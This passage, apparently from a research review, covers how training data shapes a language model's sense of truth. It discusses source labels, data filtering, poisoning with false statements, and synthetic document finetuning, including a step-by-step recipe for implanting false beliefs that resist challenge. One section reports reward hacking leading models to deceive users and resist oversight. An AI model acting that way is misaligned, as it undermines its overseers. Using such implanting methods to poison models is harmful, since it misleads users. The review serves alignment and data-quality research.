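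The probes succeeded when definitions began with the alias, followed by the tag. But this order trains the model to predict the tag directly from the alias, and the probes may have detected only this prediction.

The probes failed in the usual order even though tag and accuracy coincided perfectly in the first stage, so a linear signal for either would have let them succeed. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) interprets implicit meta-learning as the model inferring which source is reliable. If so, the model seems to apply the inference while it learns, without keeping an internal representation of reliability that a linear probe can read when the model later answers a question.

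Activations can hold other information about training. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on six sets of aliases in sequence. Linear probes distinguished aliases in the first set from those in the last with about 90% accuracy. After 30 more passes through all the data mixed together, their accuracy was still about 63%, compared with 50% by chance. The model is different, but the result makes it less likely that linear probes are too weak to find traces of training in a model's activations on questions about aliases.

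### Which sources models favour in a prompt

A model can also rely on a source because of information in its prompt, which differs from learning more from that source in training. In a prompt, the claim and its source appear together, and the model's weights don't change. A source label used in training affects how the weights change, but is no longer visible when a user asks a question. Krasheninnikov and colleagues showed the difference by placing each definition directly before the question. The model learned to follow definitions with the reliable tag and ignore those with the unreliable one, even for aliases it had never trained on.

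In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested which sources models already favour. They gave 13 open-weight models two tables with conflicting facts about an invented person, place or product, and attributed each table to an invented source. They then measured how much the attributions changed the probability of an answer. For example, if a model gives an answer a probability of 50% without sources, and 58% when it is attributed to a government agency and the alternative to a social media user, the model's preference for the agency is 8 percentage points.

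The models generally ranked government agencies first, newspapers second, and named individuals and social media users last. All 13 preferred claims with a source to claims without one, and tended to prefer newspapers with a larger circulation and social media users with more followers.

Repetition reversed this ranking. When two social media users each supplied the same table, every model favoured their version over the government's, with preferences shifting by an average of 34 points. Preferences shifted by only 6 points when both users were listed above a single copy of the table, but by 30 when one user's table appeared twice. The models were therefore responding mainly to repeated text, not to the number of people who agreed. Telling the models to consider credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually didn't restore the original ranking. Fine-tuning Gemma-3-4B to give the same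 answer with and without the repetition, combined with a prompt about credibility, reduced the repetition bias by up to 79% and kept at least 72.5% of the original preference.

Models find it easier to prefer newspapers to social media than to tell a good newspaper from a bad one. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models numerical questions, then told them that a real news site gave a different answer. The models changed their answers more for reliable sites than for unreliable ones about as often as expected by chance, and a site's popularity influenced them about twice as much as its reliability. Larger and newer models did no better.

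Some current models recognise the more reliable source but don't act on it. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) told models about two sources that disagreed and how often each had been right before, then swapped the sources' records. GPT-6 Sol always identified the source with the better record, and the swap moved its choices by 100 percentage points. GPT-5.4 also always identified the better source, but its choices moved by only 6 points. Qwen3.8-27B identified it 99.5% of the time, but its choices did not move.

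Post-training also shapes at least some of these preferences. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) found that models often favour particular news outlets, journals and shops even when the content is the same. Two assistants built from the same Llama base model had markedly different preferences. A developer who changed the labels in a pretraining corpus might therefore see little of the effect in the finished assistant.

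### What this means for labels in a corpus

The tag experiments suggest that a developer could use source labels to keep unreliable documents in the corpus, so that the model learns to recognise them but treats less of their content as fact. The pretraining runs did not measure this use of labels. The developer would not need to check every claim, because the model could infer a source's reliability from how well it agrees with other documents.

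Relying on consistency to judge sources is also the main weakness. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that widespread conspiracy theories or misconceptions could make an unreliable source look consistent. Copying could have the same effect. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the biographies that supported one group of newspapers reworded the same facts, and nothing indicated that these biographies came from independent witnesses. A model trained on the web might likewise learn to trust the sources that other sites copy most.

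Another risk is that a perfectly reliable label can replace a model's own judgement. *Correct Labels Are Not Enough* (Jia and Wu, 2026) supports this theoretical concern with tests on multiple-choice questions. Jia and Wu fine-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on questions in which the note "(Reward: 5)" always marked the correct option. When they moved the note to a wrong option, the models chose that option 97% to 100% of the time. Replacing "Reward" with a nonsense word had the same effect, and telling two of the models to ignore the note made almost no difference. The models still averaged 72% to 78% on these questions without the note, so an ordinary accuracy test would have missed the problem. On mathematics questions, they scored only 32% to 41% without it, compared with 81% to 87% for models trained with a note that was right half the time. However, a note on an answer is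 much more direct than a label on a web page.

It is unclear how far the tag experiments apply to real corpora. In the first stage, the model read the same set of about 16,000 short documents 20 times. There were only two sources, and in the main experiment each was completely consistent. Real websites are right about some things and wrong about others, and most of their claims are about subjects that many other sites cover. In experiments with longer synthetic documents, models believed credible-looking documents only slightly more than others, which suggests that cues to reliability may influence models less when the text is realistic.

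Even a large effect would improve a model's accuracy more directly than its honesty, because a model with fewer false beliefs can still output statements it represents as false. None of the tag experiments created an incentive for the model to do so.

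## Pretraining runs that add or remove unwanted text

A developer could remove unreliable documents instead of labelling them, unless the model needs some false text to learn to represent truth, as it does in the toy world of Ravfogel and colleagues.

The closest full pretraining experiment varies toxic text rather than false text. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) added posts from the forum 4chan to a clean corpus. The resulting models wrote more toxic text without intervention, but steering and other corrections worked better on them.

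### Entanglement in a toy model

A model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so the directions for different concepts must overlap, and steering along one direction also changes others. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a concept as its overlap with the closest other concept. If *v*ᵢ is the direction for concept *i*, scaled to length 1, then

entanglement of *i* = the largest value of |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ| over all other concepts *j*

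A value of 0 means the direction is perpendicular to all the others, and 1 means another concept lies on the same line. The measure ignores the sign because steering towards a concept also disturbs one that points the opposite way.

For example, three directions spaced evenly in a plane are 120° apart, and each has an entanglement of 0.5. If two of them are instead 10° apart and the third is at 80° to one and 90° to the other, the third's entanglement falls to 0.17, but that of the other two rises to 0.98. When dimensions are limited, making one concept's direction less entangled can make the others more entangled.

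To test how data affects entanglement, Li and colleagues trained a transformer with four-dimensional activations on text from three artificial sources. Each source produced four distinct sequences, so the model had to fit 12 features into four dimensions. For *N* directions in *M* dimensions, the largest entanglement is at least √((*N* − *M*) / ((*N* − 1)*M*)), which is 0.43 here. In practice it averaged about 0.8. When one source was rarer than the others, its features were more entangled than average, and adding more of its text lowered their entanglement to roughly the average. The experiment suggests that extra data helps a concept that is rare in the corpus, but it gives no reason to expect the same benefit for a concept that is already common.

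### Adding 4chan posts to a clean corpus

Li and colleagues then trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, on about 20 billion tokens of C4, a filtered web corpus. In further runs, they added enough 4chan posts to make up 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the text. They kept the amount of C4 the same, so a loss of clean text could not explain any harm.

Li and colleagues fitted a linear probe to each of the model's 384 attention heads, the parallel parts of each layer's attention step, to separate toxic statements from harmless ones. The probes' average accuracy was about one percentage point higher in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the model trained with none. The difference is small, but more heads reached high accuracy, which matters because steering uses only the best heads. The probes measure separation rather than entanglement, which they computed only in the toy model, so their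 conclusion that entanglement also fell in OLMo is an inference.

The table compares the clean model with the one whose pretraining data was 10% 4chan text. An automatic rater scored the toxicity of the models' output from 0 to 100, and the loss was measured on ordinary web text.

| | Clean: toxicity | Clean: loss | 10% 4chan: toxicity | 10% 4chan: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 41.4 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 2.62 |
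| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 2.62 | 29.1 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 3.23 |

Weak steering left the 4chan model less toxic than strong steering left the clean model, and it did much less damage to the model's predictions. Toxicity after steering was lowest with 10% 4chan text. It rose at higher shares but stayed below the clean model's. Preference training, which rewards a model for choosing better answers over worse ones, also worked best at 10% to 15%. It left toxicity at 38.9 in the clean model and 27.5 in the model with 10% 4chan text.

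Without steering, the model's toxicity on a second set of prompts rose from 31.2 to 46.1. If a developer publishes the weights of such a model, anyone can run it without the steering.

The evidence for lower entanglement is mixed. Steering along a less entangled direction should raise the loss less, but strong steering raised it by 0.61 in the 4chan model and by 0.28 in the clean one. However, the same nominal strength may push the two models by different amounts, so comparing them at similar losses is fairer. On the second set of prompts, this comparison shows little advantage for the 4chan model, which had a toxicity of 14.3 at a loss of 2.85, while the clean model had 13.3 at 2.88. The 4chan models had also trained on more text in total, and on more informal text, so toxic data may not fully explain the gains.

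### From toxicity to falsehood

A reader can usually recognize a toxic sentence from its text alone. But "The capital of France is Marseille" looks just like a true sentence, and only someone who knows the capital can tell that it is false.

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, explain why this difference matters. They trained models on small samples of unfiltered web text and on five filtered versions of it. Large enough models, trained for long enough, did best when trained on the unfiltered text, and even benefited from extra documents whose words were shuffled. But they expect false text that looks like good text to be an exception, because it puts the wrong continuation after a familiar input, whereas junk gives the model unfamiliar inputs that it can learn to handle separately. The shuffled documents caused a mild version of this problem, since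 the benefit of adding them disappeared on the first token of a document, where there was no earlier text to indicate whether the document was shuffled.

The toxicity result would carry over to truth only if recognisable falsehood were rare in the original corpus, as toxic text is in C4. The model would also have to identify the added text as false, from its own knowledge or the text's style, and the added text would have to leave that knowledge intact. Toxic posts are unlikely to make a model represent toxic text as harmless, but false statements can change what it represents as true.

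Falsehood is probably not rare enough. Mohri and colleagues searched Common Crawl, the web archive behind most pretraining corpora, for documents related to exam questions in four subjects, and used a language model to judge whether each document supported or contradicted the correct answer. Of the documents that did either, about 6% to 8% contradicted the answer in astronomy, biology and medical genetics, and none did in world religions. This is a small sample of uncontroversial facts, but the share in three subjects is far above the one in a thousand that was enough in the toy world. Safety filters often target things other than falsehood. Those described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, remove duplicates, personal data and sexual or other "not safe for work" content.

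Toxicity and falsehood may still be linked inside a model. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a feature in a model's activations that corresponds to a toxic persona. Steering the model towards this persona made it better at predicting incorrect advice in every dataset tested, and worse at predicting correct advice in almost every one. Toxic text might therefore help a model represent the kind of author who gives bad advice. That would be more useful for detecting such authors than for detecting honest mistakes, such as an error in an encyclopaedia.

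### What repeated falsehoods do to particular facts

Researchers can more easily test whether false text leaves a model's knowledge intact, because they can continue pretraining an existing model on chosen falsehoods. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) did this with Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They paired each of 52 well-established facts, such as that the cheetah is the fastest animal, with one plausible false answer, such as the tiger. The training text restated these claims in the style of news, forums, encyclopaedias, social media and academic papers. Depending on the run, 10%, 50%, 90% or 100% of the restatements were false.

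With 10% false text, the models gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time. With 50%, they gave it 27% to 33% of the time, and with 90% or more, over 55%. The share of unclear answers hardly changed, so the models mostly switched answers rather than becoming less certain. For each fact, the answer tended to change suddenly after a long stable period.

Churina and colleagues looked for where the change occurred by applying the model's final output step to the activations of earlier layers, which roughly shows the answer each layer would produce. In a 36-layer model, the false answer gained its advantage mainly in layers 25 to 36. Replacing the altered model's activations at a single layer with those of the original model restored the correct answer in up to 56.8% of cases. Late layers worked best, but this is partly an effect of the method, because a late replacement leaves the altered model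 few layers in which to change the answer back.

The late change might mean that the model still represents the truth in its middle layers and overrides it later. If so, a probe could detect the falsehood. But the method compares two possible answers and does not measure whether the model represents a statement as true. Churina and colleagues did not fit truth probes, so their results don't show whether a truth direction would class "the tiger is the fastest animal" as true after this training.

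The damage also spread beyond the chosen facts. Scores on a test of common sense fell sharply, while scores on TruthfulQA and a test of alignment mostly stayed the same. The models also answered the same questions correctly less often in Russian, but they gave unclear answers more often than the false one. After longer training on false text, some models could no longer explain their answers and fell into repetitive loops. The training text contained only these 52 items, so the experiment exaggerates the effect these falsehoods would have in a varied corpus.

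### False answers and the decisions based on them

A direct question may not reveal how far a falsehood has spread. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", then used them in a guessing game. A fixed rule picked a country's capital from eight cities, using only the model's yes-or-no answers to questions such as whether the capital was one of four named cities.

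After training on 1,000 false statements per country, the models preferred the false capital in 96% to 100% of direct comparisons. In the game, the rule picked it only 3% to 21% of the time, 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than after matched training on true statements. The models had learned to give a false answer without consistently treating it as true. This is a poor example of a belief by Herrmann and Levinstein's coherence criterion, and a truth probe might give different results for different wordings of the same statement.

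The opposite mismatch also occurred. With half as many false statements, a 0.5-billion-parameter model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, but those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which the choice changed from the true capital to the false one.

Further training on true statements did not always repair the damage from false ones. In one series of runs, false statements had replaced the true ones, so that each country was paired with another country's capital. After further training on the truth, the models again preferred the true capital in at least 96% of comparisons, but they won only 10.8% of games, no better than random choice. Models that had never seen the false statements won 88.4% after the same training. In another series, the corpus had included both the true and the false statements, and the models won 82.7% of games after further training on the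 truth. Keeping true statements in the corpus may therefore limit the damage, though the two series also differed in other ways and each used only three runs.

Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation about Australia's bushfires of 2019–20. Police in New South Wales took legal action against 183 people and charged 24 over fires allegedly lit on purpose. Facebook posts misreported this as more than 180 arrests for arson. Passages from these posts made up only 1.76% of a short training run, but in 15 of 36 answers the resulting models claimed that there had been arson arrests, compared with 1 of 36 after neutral training. Only seven of the 15 gave the figure 183. In a follow-up, models trained on passages that mentioned "arrests for arson" but gave the correct figure of 24 still made the claim in 58% of answers.

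The bushfire posts had a large effect although they made up under 2% of the text, while 10% false text changed few answers in the experiment by Churina and colleagues. The two experiments used different tests, but they also differed in how much true text they included on the same subject. In the experiment by Churina and colleagues, nine in ten statements about cheetahs were true, whereas the bushfire runs contained no correct account of the arrests. The effect of false text probably depends more on the balance of true and false text on a subject than on the share of false text in the whole corpus.

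### Removing knowledge and weakening a concept

The strongest results for filtering come from attempts to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models after removing documents related to biological threats. The models did about as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated tests. They also withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, on 300 million tokens, meant to restore the missing knowledge. Earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, failed within a few hundred steps. The filtered models could still use dangerous information that appeared in the prompt.

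Filtering single tokens instead of whole documents can be even more effective. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. An unfiltered model could predict medical text as well as the largest filtered model with only one seven-thousandth of the computing power. The filtered model was also easier to train to refuse medical questions than an unfiltered one.

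Filtering out harmful text as a broad category has worked less well. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different versions of a web corpus, gave them the usual safety training, then fine-tuned them on mathematics problems. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests afterwards.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
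|---|---|
| Unfiltered text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and harmful text rewritten with explanations | 33.6% |
| The same, plus examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral lessons | 20.0% |

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small set of documents, but not for tendencies such as toxicity, which a model can display without any particular knowledge. Rathi and Radford's related explanation is that a model with no medical training can refuse medical questions just by detecting unfamiliar words, but to recognise toxic text it must detect harmful uses of familiar ones. Their probes support this explanation. The probes separated medical from non-medical text almost as well in filtered models as in unfiltered ones, but were worse at separating neurology from infectious disease in the filtered models.

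Truth resembles toxicity in this respect. In a corpus with no false sentences, every word of "Denver is in Vietnam" would still be common, so falsehood would never look like an unfamiliar subject. Removing all falsehood could therefore weaken the model's general concept of truth. But a particular false theory is more like medical knowledge, because it has its own names, numbers and arguments. A developer who removes every document that promotes the theory can keep the model from learning its details, but the model may also know less about how to rebut it.

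Training on false documents is not a reliable way to remove knowledge either. O'Brien and colleagues rewrote documents about biological threats to make them false and added them late in training. They found no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and fine-tuning filtered models on the false documents often raised their scores on the knowledge that filtering was meant to remove.

### When to introduce marked text

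Maini and colleagues got their best result, a success rate of about 8%, by also keeping harmful text and marking it with a special token. They inserted the token at random places in harmful passages and trained the model to predict it like any other token. While the model writes, a search procedure can drop the continuations most likely to lead to the special token. When the token appeared only in fine-tuning, the success rate was about 30%.

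Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, added the rewritten text, refusals and marked passages from the start of training, after 20% of it, after 60%, or never. Until then, the models trained only on safe text. With ordinary generation, the base models that received the additions after 20% or 60% were the safest, and the one trained only on safe text was the least safe. When the search procedure used the token, including the additions from the start worked best.

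Linear probes also separated safe from harmful text most cleanly when pretraining included marked passages from early on. This is the most direct evidence that marking text in pretraining can strengthen a representation, although the probes tested for harm, not truth. Models that started earlier also trained on more of the special material, so timing may not explain the whole difference.

Labels did harm in the grammar study by Higuchi and colleagues, but they probably don't here, because the model had to predict the mark. The mark had a 5% chance of appearing at each position, so the first one came after about 20 tokens on average. Until then, the model could predict it only by judging the text. Afterwards, the mark was in the context and could influence how the model learned from the rest of the passage. A mark for false text might work the same way, if the model could recognise the falsehood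 that early.

### How much false text to keep, and where

None of these experiments supports adding false text to a corpus. Li and colleagues found that 10% was the best share for toxic posts in a model with a billion parameters, and they advise developers to find the right amount by experiment. Their design would work equally well with false text and truth probes, but none of these researchers tried it. Until someone does, the best-supported choice is to leave scattered errors in place and make sure accurate documents greatly outnumber false ones on each subject that matters. Where one false account dominates a subject, removing some of the documents that repeat it or adding accurate ones should help more than cleaning the whole corpus.

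False text that isn't marked as false is probably most dangerous late in training. Churina and colleagues changed what finished models said with small amounts of text, as did Tian and Rizoiu, and a developer who adds a narrow collection of documents in midtraining could do the same by accident. However, no one has compared the effects of the same false text early and late in training. The theory also implies that false statements are better kept together in their own documents.

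A developer who can identify a false passage can also mark or rewrite it. Marking has worked for harmful text but has not been tested on falsehoods in pretraining. There is a little direct evidence for rewriting. When Tian and Rizoiu trained models on corrected versions of the bushfire posts, 3 of 36 answers claimed there had been arson arrests, far fewer than after training on the originals.

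## Fine-tuning on synthetic documents that assert false facts

Like Tian and Rizoiu, Churina and colleagues changed what models said by training them on false statements, but did not fit truth probes. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained models on thousands of machine-written documents that all treated a false claim as true. For most claims, a truth probe then classified the false claim as true and the fact it replaced as false. This is the most direct evidence that designed documents can change what a model represents as true, although it covers only individual claims implanted in models that had already finished training.

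### How researchers make and use the documents

The method is known as synthetic document finetuning (SDF). Slocum and colleagues adapted it from a recipe that appeared on Anthropic's research blog in April 2025. One of their false claims was that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The procedure has five steps:

1. *Describe a world.* The researchers write several paragraphs about a world in which the claim holds, with background, supporting evidence and consequences. This settles questions that the bare claim leaves open. If gravity weakened with the cube of distance, for example, would a year on Earth have a different length?
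2. *List document types.* A language model suggests kinds of document that could mention the claim, such as textbooks, news articles and academic papers.
3. *Propose ideas.* For each type, the model suggests specific documents.
4. *Draft and revise.* The model writes each document in full, then criticises and rewrites it.
5. *Mix and train.* The researchers add an equal number of ordinary web pages and train an existing assistant to predict all this text.

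Each claim had 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens, or 20 million tokens, which cost about $80 to generate. Every document began with a short marker that the model read but was not trained to predict, much like the web addresses in MeCo. The marker and the web pages made the model less likely to mention cakes in unrelated conversations.

### Testing how deeply a model believes a claim

Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. They sorted the claims into four grades of plausibility, partly by whether the claimed event came before or after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data ends.

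| Grade | Example | What it conflicts with |
|---|---|---|
| After the cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing in the training data |
| Before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Reports of a recent event |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

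The paper compares SDF with two other methods. One is a system prompt, the best of 20 that Claude wrote to persuade the model of the claim. The other, AlphaEdit, directly changes the weights that link a subject to a fact about it.

The researchers tested generality with tasks that involved the claim only indirectly. For the cake claim, the model might write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, or estimate what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the truth, and the researchers discarded ambiguous answers. Both SDF and prompting made models apply the claims in these tasks, though less so for egregious claims. AlphaEdit mostly failed to do this. The gravity claim even affected a model's estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

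SDF was much better than prompting at getting models to maintain false claims when challenged. Researchers told the model that its recent training had included something false, asked it to find the error in a text that repeated the claim, or had Claude argue against the claim for four turns. Models trained with SDF usually maintained all but the most egregious claims, while prompted models often abandoned theirs. Longer reasoning made little difference. Qwen3-32B changed its position during its reasoning in at most 10% of cases.

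Some of the implanted beliefs were inconsistent. The model trained on the gravity claim used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but recognised it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. These answers fail Herrmann and Levinstein's coherence criterion, even though the model would pass a test containing only physics problems.

### What truth probes found

To test the models' internal representations, Slocum and colleagues trained probes on activations from layer 35 of each altered model, using true and false answers to 200 general-knowledge questions. They then applied the probes to questions about the implanted claim, each with one answer that matched the claim and one that matched the original fact. An implanted claim passed only if the probe classified the false answer as true and the true answer as false.

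Most claims implanted by synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) passed, but the most egregious ones failed. For the claims that passed, the model had therefore both added the new claim to its knowledge and come to represent the old fact as false.

Prompted claims also did well on this test, even though prompted models often abandoned them when challenged. So a standard probe can't distinguish a claim the model would maintain under pressure from one it would abandon. This fits the earlier finding that role-play in a conversation can reverse Gemma's truth direction. The probe result for SDF is convincing mainly because the same models also maintained their claims when challenged.

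### A stricter probe

A standard probe is trained only on ordinary facts, so it might miss a direction that distinguishes implanted falsehoods from the truth. Slocum and colleagues looked for such a direction by training an adversarial probe on implanted falsehoods labelled false.

For this test, they implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a single model, the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. They added 20 facts that they had not implanted, trained the probe on true and false statements about 59 of the 60 facts, and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for every fact. They included the implanted true facts to prevent the probe from succeeding just by recognising that a fact came from synthetic documents. That was plausible because *Fresh in memory* had shown that activations can reveal when a model learned something.

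The adversarial probe detected most of the implanted falsehoods, including the subtle and egregious ones, but only two of the five about events before the cutoff and none about events after it.

The misses on the later events are the least surprising, because the model had never learned what really happened, so its activations could not reveal a conflict with the truth. The misses on the three earlier events are better evidence that documents can replace something a model has learned. But a miss shows only that no direction learned from the other 59 facts worked on that claim, and a direction specific to the claim might still exist.

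A successful detection also does not prove that the model disbelieves a claim. Slocum and colleagues broke the probe's direction down into simpler features. Some related to conspiracy theories and false geography, as expected of a truth probe, but others responded to hypothetical scenarios or to words suggesting that something is normal. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text did, so the probe may have partly detected their style.

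### Which documents change a model's beliefs

The most useful finding for corpus design is that the model's belief depends heavily on how consistent the documents are with the world description and how directly they state the claim, and much less on how realistic they are. Slocum and colleagues showed this by starting with poor documents and having Claude improve one feature at a time. The poor documents contradicted the description in places, mentioned the claim only vaguely and contained placeholders such as "[Name Here]".

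The apparent credibility of the sources also had little effect. Belief in the false facts was about equally strong whether the documents cited well-known people and institutions, invented ones, or none. Replacing technical language with everyday words weakened belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic.

To test the effect of variety, the researchers kept the corpus at 40,000 documents and changed how many distinct prompts they used to generate them. At one extreme, every document paraphrased the world description. Models trained on these paraphrases answered direct questions about as well as the others but were much worse at applying the claim in related tasks. This may help explain why the models that Tian and Rizoiu trained on short statements about false capitals rarely acted on them in the guessing game, though another reason may be that those claims were egregiously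 false.

Belief in a false claim usually emerged after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens, and more documents helped when the claim was egregious. The best predictor of success was the probability that the original model gave to the false answer, which explained about 60% of the variation between claims on most tests. The model's rating of a claim's plausibility was a weaker predictor.

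These results suggest that a developer who removes only amateurish or disreputable pages could miss the most influential falsehoods. A false account is more likely to change a model's beliefs if many different documents state it plainly and agree on the details. This fits Krestnikov's finding that models learn most coherent errors as readily as the truth. Including varied documents that state a fact, agree about it and use it should likewise help reinforce accurate information.

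But these experiments did not test consistency grouping, which is different from agreement about one claim. Their training mix also had no accurate documents contradicting the false ones, so they show what makes a one-sided set of documents persuasive but leave open how a model would resolve a conflict between two sides in the same corpus.

### Warnings that a document is false

Slocum and colleagues tested whether labelling false documents would stop a model trained on them from believing their claims. They opened every document with a notice that it was synthetic and intended to make language models believe something false. In another version, they also specified which parts were false. Both notices weakened belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on belief in other claims. When asked directly whether such a document could be trusted, the model readily recognised that it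 was false.

In the earlier tag experiments, models learned less from sources tagged as unreliable, but other training documents contradicted those sources. Here, nothing else in the fine-tuning data showed that the documents with warnings were wrong. A label for false text may therefore need both a clear meaning and other documents in the corpus that contradict the text it marks.

One kind of warning did keep the model from believing the claim. The researchers replaced the documents with conversations and told the model at the start of each to pretend that the claim was true. Slocum and colleagues suggest that this training changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers. The same instruction was less effective at the top of documents, where it fully prevented belief only for egregious claims.

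### Traces in unrelated text

Training on thousands of documents about one subject also affects how a model processes everything else. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, measured this in 33 models with narrow fine-tuning, 20 of which had been through SDF. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 unrelated web texts and recorded the activations at the first five tokens in a middle layer. At each position, they averaged the difference

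δ = *h*(after fine-tuning) − *h*(before fine-tuning)

over all the texts. If fine-tuning had affected only the chosen subject, δ should have had little to do with that subject. But when the researchers translated δ into the tokens it most resembled, between 20% and 80% of them related to the subject of the fine-tuning, depending on the model. Steering with δ made the models write text similar to the fine-tuning data.

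An AI agent with access to these results identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models after at most five exchanges with each. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with 50 exchanges.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. When every document is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by always favouring text about cakes. Undoing the change along δ made three small models worse at predicting the synthetic documents and two of them better at predicting ordinary web text.

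Mixing in other text reduced the traces. Adding one web page for every ten synthetic documents had a large effect, and with equal numbers of each, the agent generally failed to identify the subject. For Llama 3.2 1B, however, even the smaller amount of web text also weakened belief in the implanted claims. Slocum and colleagues used equal numbers in their main experiments, so the traces probably affected their probe results less than they would have without mixing.

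Researchers sometimes want the opposite effect. In *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, Højmark and Scheurer (2026) of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, found that models could often recall an implanted fact but did not use it in relevant tasks. To get models to use the fact more often, they dropped the marker and, in some experiments, the web pages. Writing documents closer to the task also helped. For example, a document about the same kind of program would affect a programming task when a general statement about regulators' coding preferences might not.

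### A belief that did not affect later learning

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested whether an implanted belief affects what a model learns next. They studied reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. A model that learns to reward hack during training can become broadly misaligned, for instance deceiving users or resisting oversight. Telling the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable can prevent this broader misalignment. Jose and Stastny tried to get the same result by training the model on synthetic documents beforehand.

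Researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents, or 200 million tokens, that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix flaws. Afterwards, the model approved of reward hacking much more often, even when the researchers challenged it. They then rewarded the model for passing incorrect tests on 103 coding problems, which it could do only by cheating.

The documents did not protect the model. Its misalignment scores after this training ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had learned to cheat without being trained on the documents. Models that were told during training that cheating was acceptable scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat.

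Documents could still create a new association. The researchers trained another model on about 19,000 documents claiming that reward hackers judge actions by their consequences. After learning to cheat, this model began to reason that way about ethical questions, whereas the original model did not. Jose and Stastny conclude that, at this scale, SDF can add an association but does not easily override an existing one. The probe results were similar, in that the claims easiest to implant were those that conflicted least with the model's existing knowledge.

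The experiment tested only one model and one existing association, and the researchers did not use probes. It also concerned an attitude to a practice, which is harder to call true or false than a claim about cakes. The documents may even have strengthened the link between cheating and misalignment by discussing the two together. Still, a model can pass demanding tests of what it believes and then generalise from later training as if it believed something else.

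### Believing whatever the prompt states

Ordinary SDF needs a new training run for every claim. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained a single model to accept any claim that appears in a marked field of its prompt. They put a different claim in the field before each set of synthetic documents, then tested the model on claims it had not seen in training. They counted an answer as belief only if the model acted on the claim without mentioning that it came from the prompt.

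On simple questions, the original model, Qwen3-8B, met this standard 9% of the time. This rose to 65% after training on documents about 100 claims and to 86% with 10,000 claims. When a user pushed back, these beliefs were weaker than those from ordinary SDF.

The researchers also looked for signs of disbelief inside the model by translating its middle-layer activations into words and counting how often words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared. In the original model, these words appeared much more often when the marked field contained a false claim than when it contained a true one, but in the trained model the difference was small. This is weaker evidence than a truth probe would provide, because a model could represent a claim as false without these words appearing.

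Unlike ordinary SDF, this training taught the model a general rule, to treat whatever appears in one place as true. The model applied the rule to new claims, which suggests that training can change both a model's view of particular facts and how it decides what to treat as true. However, the rule made the model's answers depend less on what it already knew, and a developer would want the opposite.

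### Moving a fact is not sharpening the boundary

SDF can move one claim across a truth probe's boundary between true and false without moving the boundary or making other statements easier to tell apart. Suppose a probe's scores are normally distributed, with an average of 1 for true statements, −1 for false ones and a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. AUROC is then 0.921. If new documents raise one of 100 false statements to the average score of the true ones, AUROC falls slightly, to 0.917. If training improved the probe's ability to separate true from false more generally, the scores of true and false statements that the documents never mention would also move further apart. With averages of 1.5 and −1.5 and the same standard deviation, AUROC would rise to 0.983.

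The few measurements of what SDF does to other knowledge point in different directions. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether 24 real things and 24 fictional ones were real, and calculated

reality separation = average *p*(real) for real things − average *p*(real) for fictional things

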